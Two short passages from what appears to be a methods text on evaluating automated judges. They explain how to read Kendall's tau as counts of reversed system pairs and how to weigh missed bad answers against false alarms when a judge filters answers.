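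Agreement on the ranking of many systems should be reported as a correlation over systems. Kendall's tau is useful for this because readers can convert it into a number of reversed pairs. With 12 systems, a tau of 0.91 means that three of the 66 pairs are in the wrong order. If those are the three pairs among the top three systems, the ranking puts the best systems in reverse order. A report should therefore name the reversed pairs, or at least give the agreement among the top systems separately.

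A judge that filters single answers needs good sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off it will use. A high correlation is not enough, since Llama's scores in Tiwari's study would let many poor answers through even if they ranked the answers perfectly. Balanced accuracy is not enough either, because it fixes the relative weight of the two kinds of error. With 83 bad answers and 917 good ones, missing one bad answer lowers it as much as 11 false alarms do. Judge A catches 16 more bad answers than judge B and raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra bad answer caught. It is the better filter if letting a bad answer through does more harm than four false alarms. That is almost certainly true for dangerous medical advice, but probably not for a clumsy sentence.
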